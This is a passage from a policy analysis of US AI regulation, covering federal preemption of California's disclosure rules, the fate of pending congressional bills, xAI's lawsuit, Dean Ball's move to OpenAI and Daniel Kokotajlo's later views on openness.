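Congress could end California's disclosure requirements by passing a law that preempts them. The White House wants such a law, and its March 2026 legislative recommendations called for a light national framework that would override burdensome state AI laws. President Trump's December 2025 order had already created a task force to challenge such laws in court, as CSIS notes, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute.

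None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which removes much of what market-oriented analysts hoped to gain from federal legislation. In 2025, Adam Thierer and Ball had both been open to federal disclosure rules as part of plans to restrict state ones. Under the new bills, a developer would face a federal regulator and still have to comply with the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

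The bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, which makes a law that abolishes the state rules without replacing them less likely, though President Trump could veto a stricter replacement. The state laws therefore look fairly safe from Congress for now. A lawsuit may be the larger threat, because an appeals court could still side with xAI against California's training-data law and give developers an argument against SB 53.

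### Ball and Kokotajlo two years later

Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026. His earlier record doesn't fit very well with the inference this invites, that his case for disclosure over licensing was always convenient for the companies and that one of them has now rewarded him for it. In 2025 he approved of most of SB 53 while OpenAI was lobbying to change it. In 2024 he already thought the leading developers were fairly responsible, so working for one is consistent with his earlier views.

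Ball's move to OpenAI does mean that his future opinions deserve less weight. If he said that outside audits of OpenAI were unnecessary, that would be weaker evidence than the same claim from an independent analyst, because he has an obvious interest in the answer. In 2024 he argued for disclosure on the grounds that the public shouldn't have to rely on his hunch that the companies were trustworthy, and that argument is at least as good now that he works for one of them.

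Kokotajlo has since moved much further toward openness. The 2024 proposal let companies keep their training methods secret, but in *AI 2040* his group imagines the United States and China opening their AI research to each other. This would make a secret breakthrough harder to hide, but each government would have to believe that the other was showing it everything. Illinois can require a company to open its records to an auditor, but two rival governments would have to negotiate that access, and either could withdraw it at any time.
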